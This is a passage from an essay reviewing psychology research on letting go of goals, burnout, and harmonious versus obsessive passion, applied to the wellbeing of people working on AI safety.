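People who let go of goals more easily are slightly less distressed, but they are not clearly happier, they make less progress, and they function a little worse. The worse functioning is surprising if giving up protects people from burnout, but the result is barely statistically significant, and "impaired functioning" also covers physical and social problems. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people found a small positive correlation of 0.08 between letting go and wellbeing. New goals looked more helpful in that analysis too, with a correlation of 0.19.

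All these relationships are modest. Even the correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the differences in wellbeing. Most of the studies measured people only once, so they can't show what caused what. For example, someone who is already depressed may find it hard to start anything new, and optimists tend to be both happier and more flexible. Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate. But about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, and those found relationships in the same direction for distress and progress.

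Critics of the essays therefore can't use this research to show that quitting would make people happy. Supporters can't use it to recommend persisting no matter what, either, because flexible people report both higher wellbeing and more progress. They also persist slightly more than others, though that result comes from only three studies.

Flexibility may be easier than it sounds because large goals contain smaller ones. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up, reports that people find it easier to leave a subgoal than the larger goal it serves. It also describes an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which optimistic people who felt in control of their lives gave up on unsolvable word puzzles sooner if they had another task to turn to. Researchers who conclude that one approach to alignment is hopeless could likewise move to another, or to work on policy, without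 giving up the aim of preventing a catastrophe. Having a second project ready should make this easier.

The evidence applies least well to people who see the larger goal as a matter of survival. Someone who abandons a career in music can come to want something else, but someone who leaves AI safety may still believe that AI will kill them. Wrosch and others argue that people suffer when they stop working towards a goal but remain attached to it. The same theory suggests that continuing to work after inwardly giving up is also harmful. Most studies used questionnaires about how people usually respond to setbacks, and hardly any could follow someone through decades of work on one problem. For people who see AI safety as a matter of survival, their own wellbeing is also only part of the decision, because stopping may harm others.

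### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Two people can persist equally long for very different reasons. The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes harmonious passion, in which someone freely chooses an activity they love and fits it in with the rest of their life, from obsessive passion, in which pressure drives them and they find it hard to stop. *Passion, Trait Self-Control, and Wellbeing* describes people with harmonious passion as finding that it fits with other things that are part of them, while those with obsessive passion may agree that "my passion controls me". One of the paper's examples concerns scientific research.

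Studies usually find less burnout among people with harmonious passion, but the results for obsessive passion are less consistent. *Stress and passion predict burnout in regular exercisers*, a 2026 study of about 330 people, found a correlation of −0.42 between harmonious passion and burnout. For obsessive passion the correlation was only 0.06, though it was 0.19 for exhaustion alone. The two kinds of passion had a correlation of 0.34 with each other, so many people had some of both.

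Studies of workers link obsessive passion to burnout more often than studies of students do. *Perceived stress and harmonious passion*, which is about entrepreneurs, summarises studies of 161 physical education teachers in Spain and 81 special education teachers in Pakistan. In both, teachers with more obsessive passion had more burnout. *Psychological Characteristics of Students with Passion for Studying* reports that some studies of students find the same link, but in others both obsessive and harmonious passion go with more engagement and less burnout, with stronger effects for harmonious passion.

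Long hours or a very hard goal don't make a passion obsessive. Yudkowsky asked people to choose the work for themselves and told most of them to stick to what is possible. Someone who chooses the work because the problem fascinates them could have a largely harmonious passion. Readers who feel they may never rest, or whose self-respect depends on saving the world, are closer to the obsessive kind. Harry Potter's rule that "it's always your fault" adds the kind of pressure Vallerand associates with obsessive passion. Soares's attempt to replace guilt with care for the result should make passion more harmonious, although nobody seems to have measured either effect.

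Entrepreneurs are probably the closest comparison to people working on AI safety, because they often identify strongly with an uncertain project. *Perceived role isolation and work addiction risk among entrepreneurs* associates obsessive passion with rigid persistence and difficulty letting go. But people in AI safety may lack the clear stopping point that a founder has when a company fails, so obsessive passion could last longer and do more harm among them.

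Most of this evidence also comes from questionnaires that people fill in once, which leaves unclear whether obsessive passion exhausts people or exhausted people start to feel that their work controls them.
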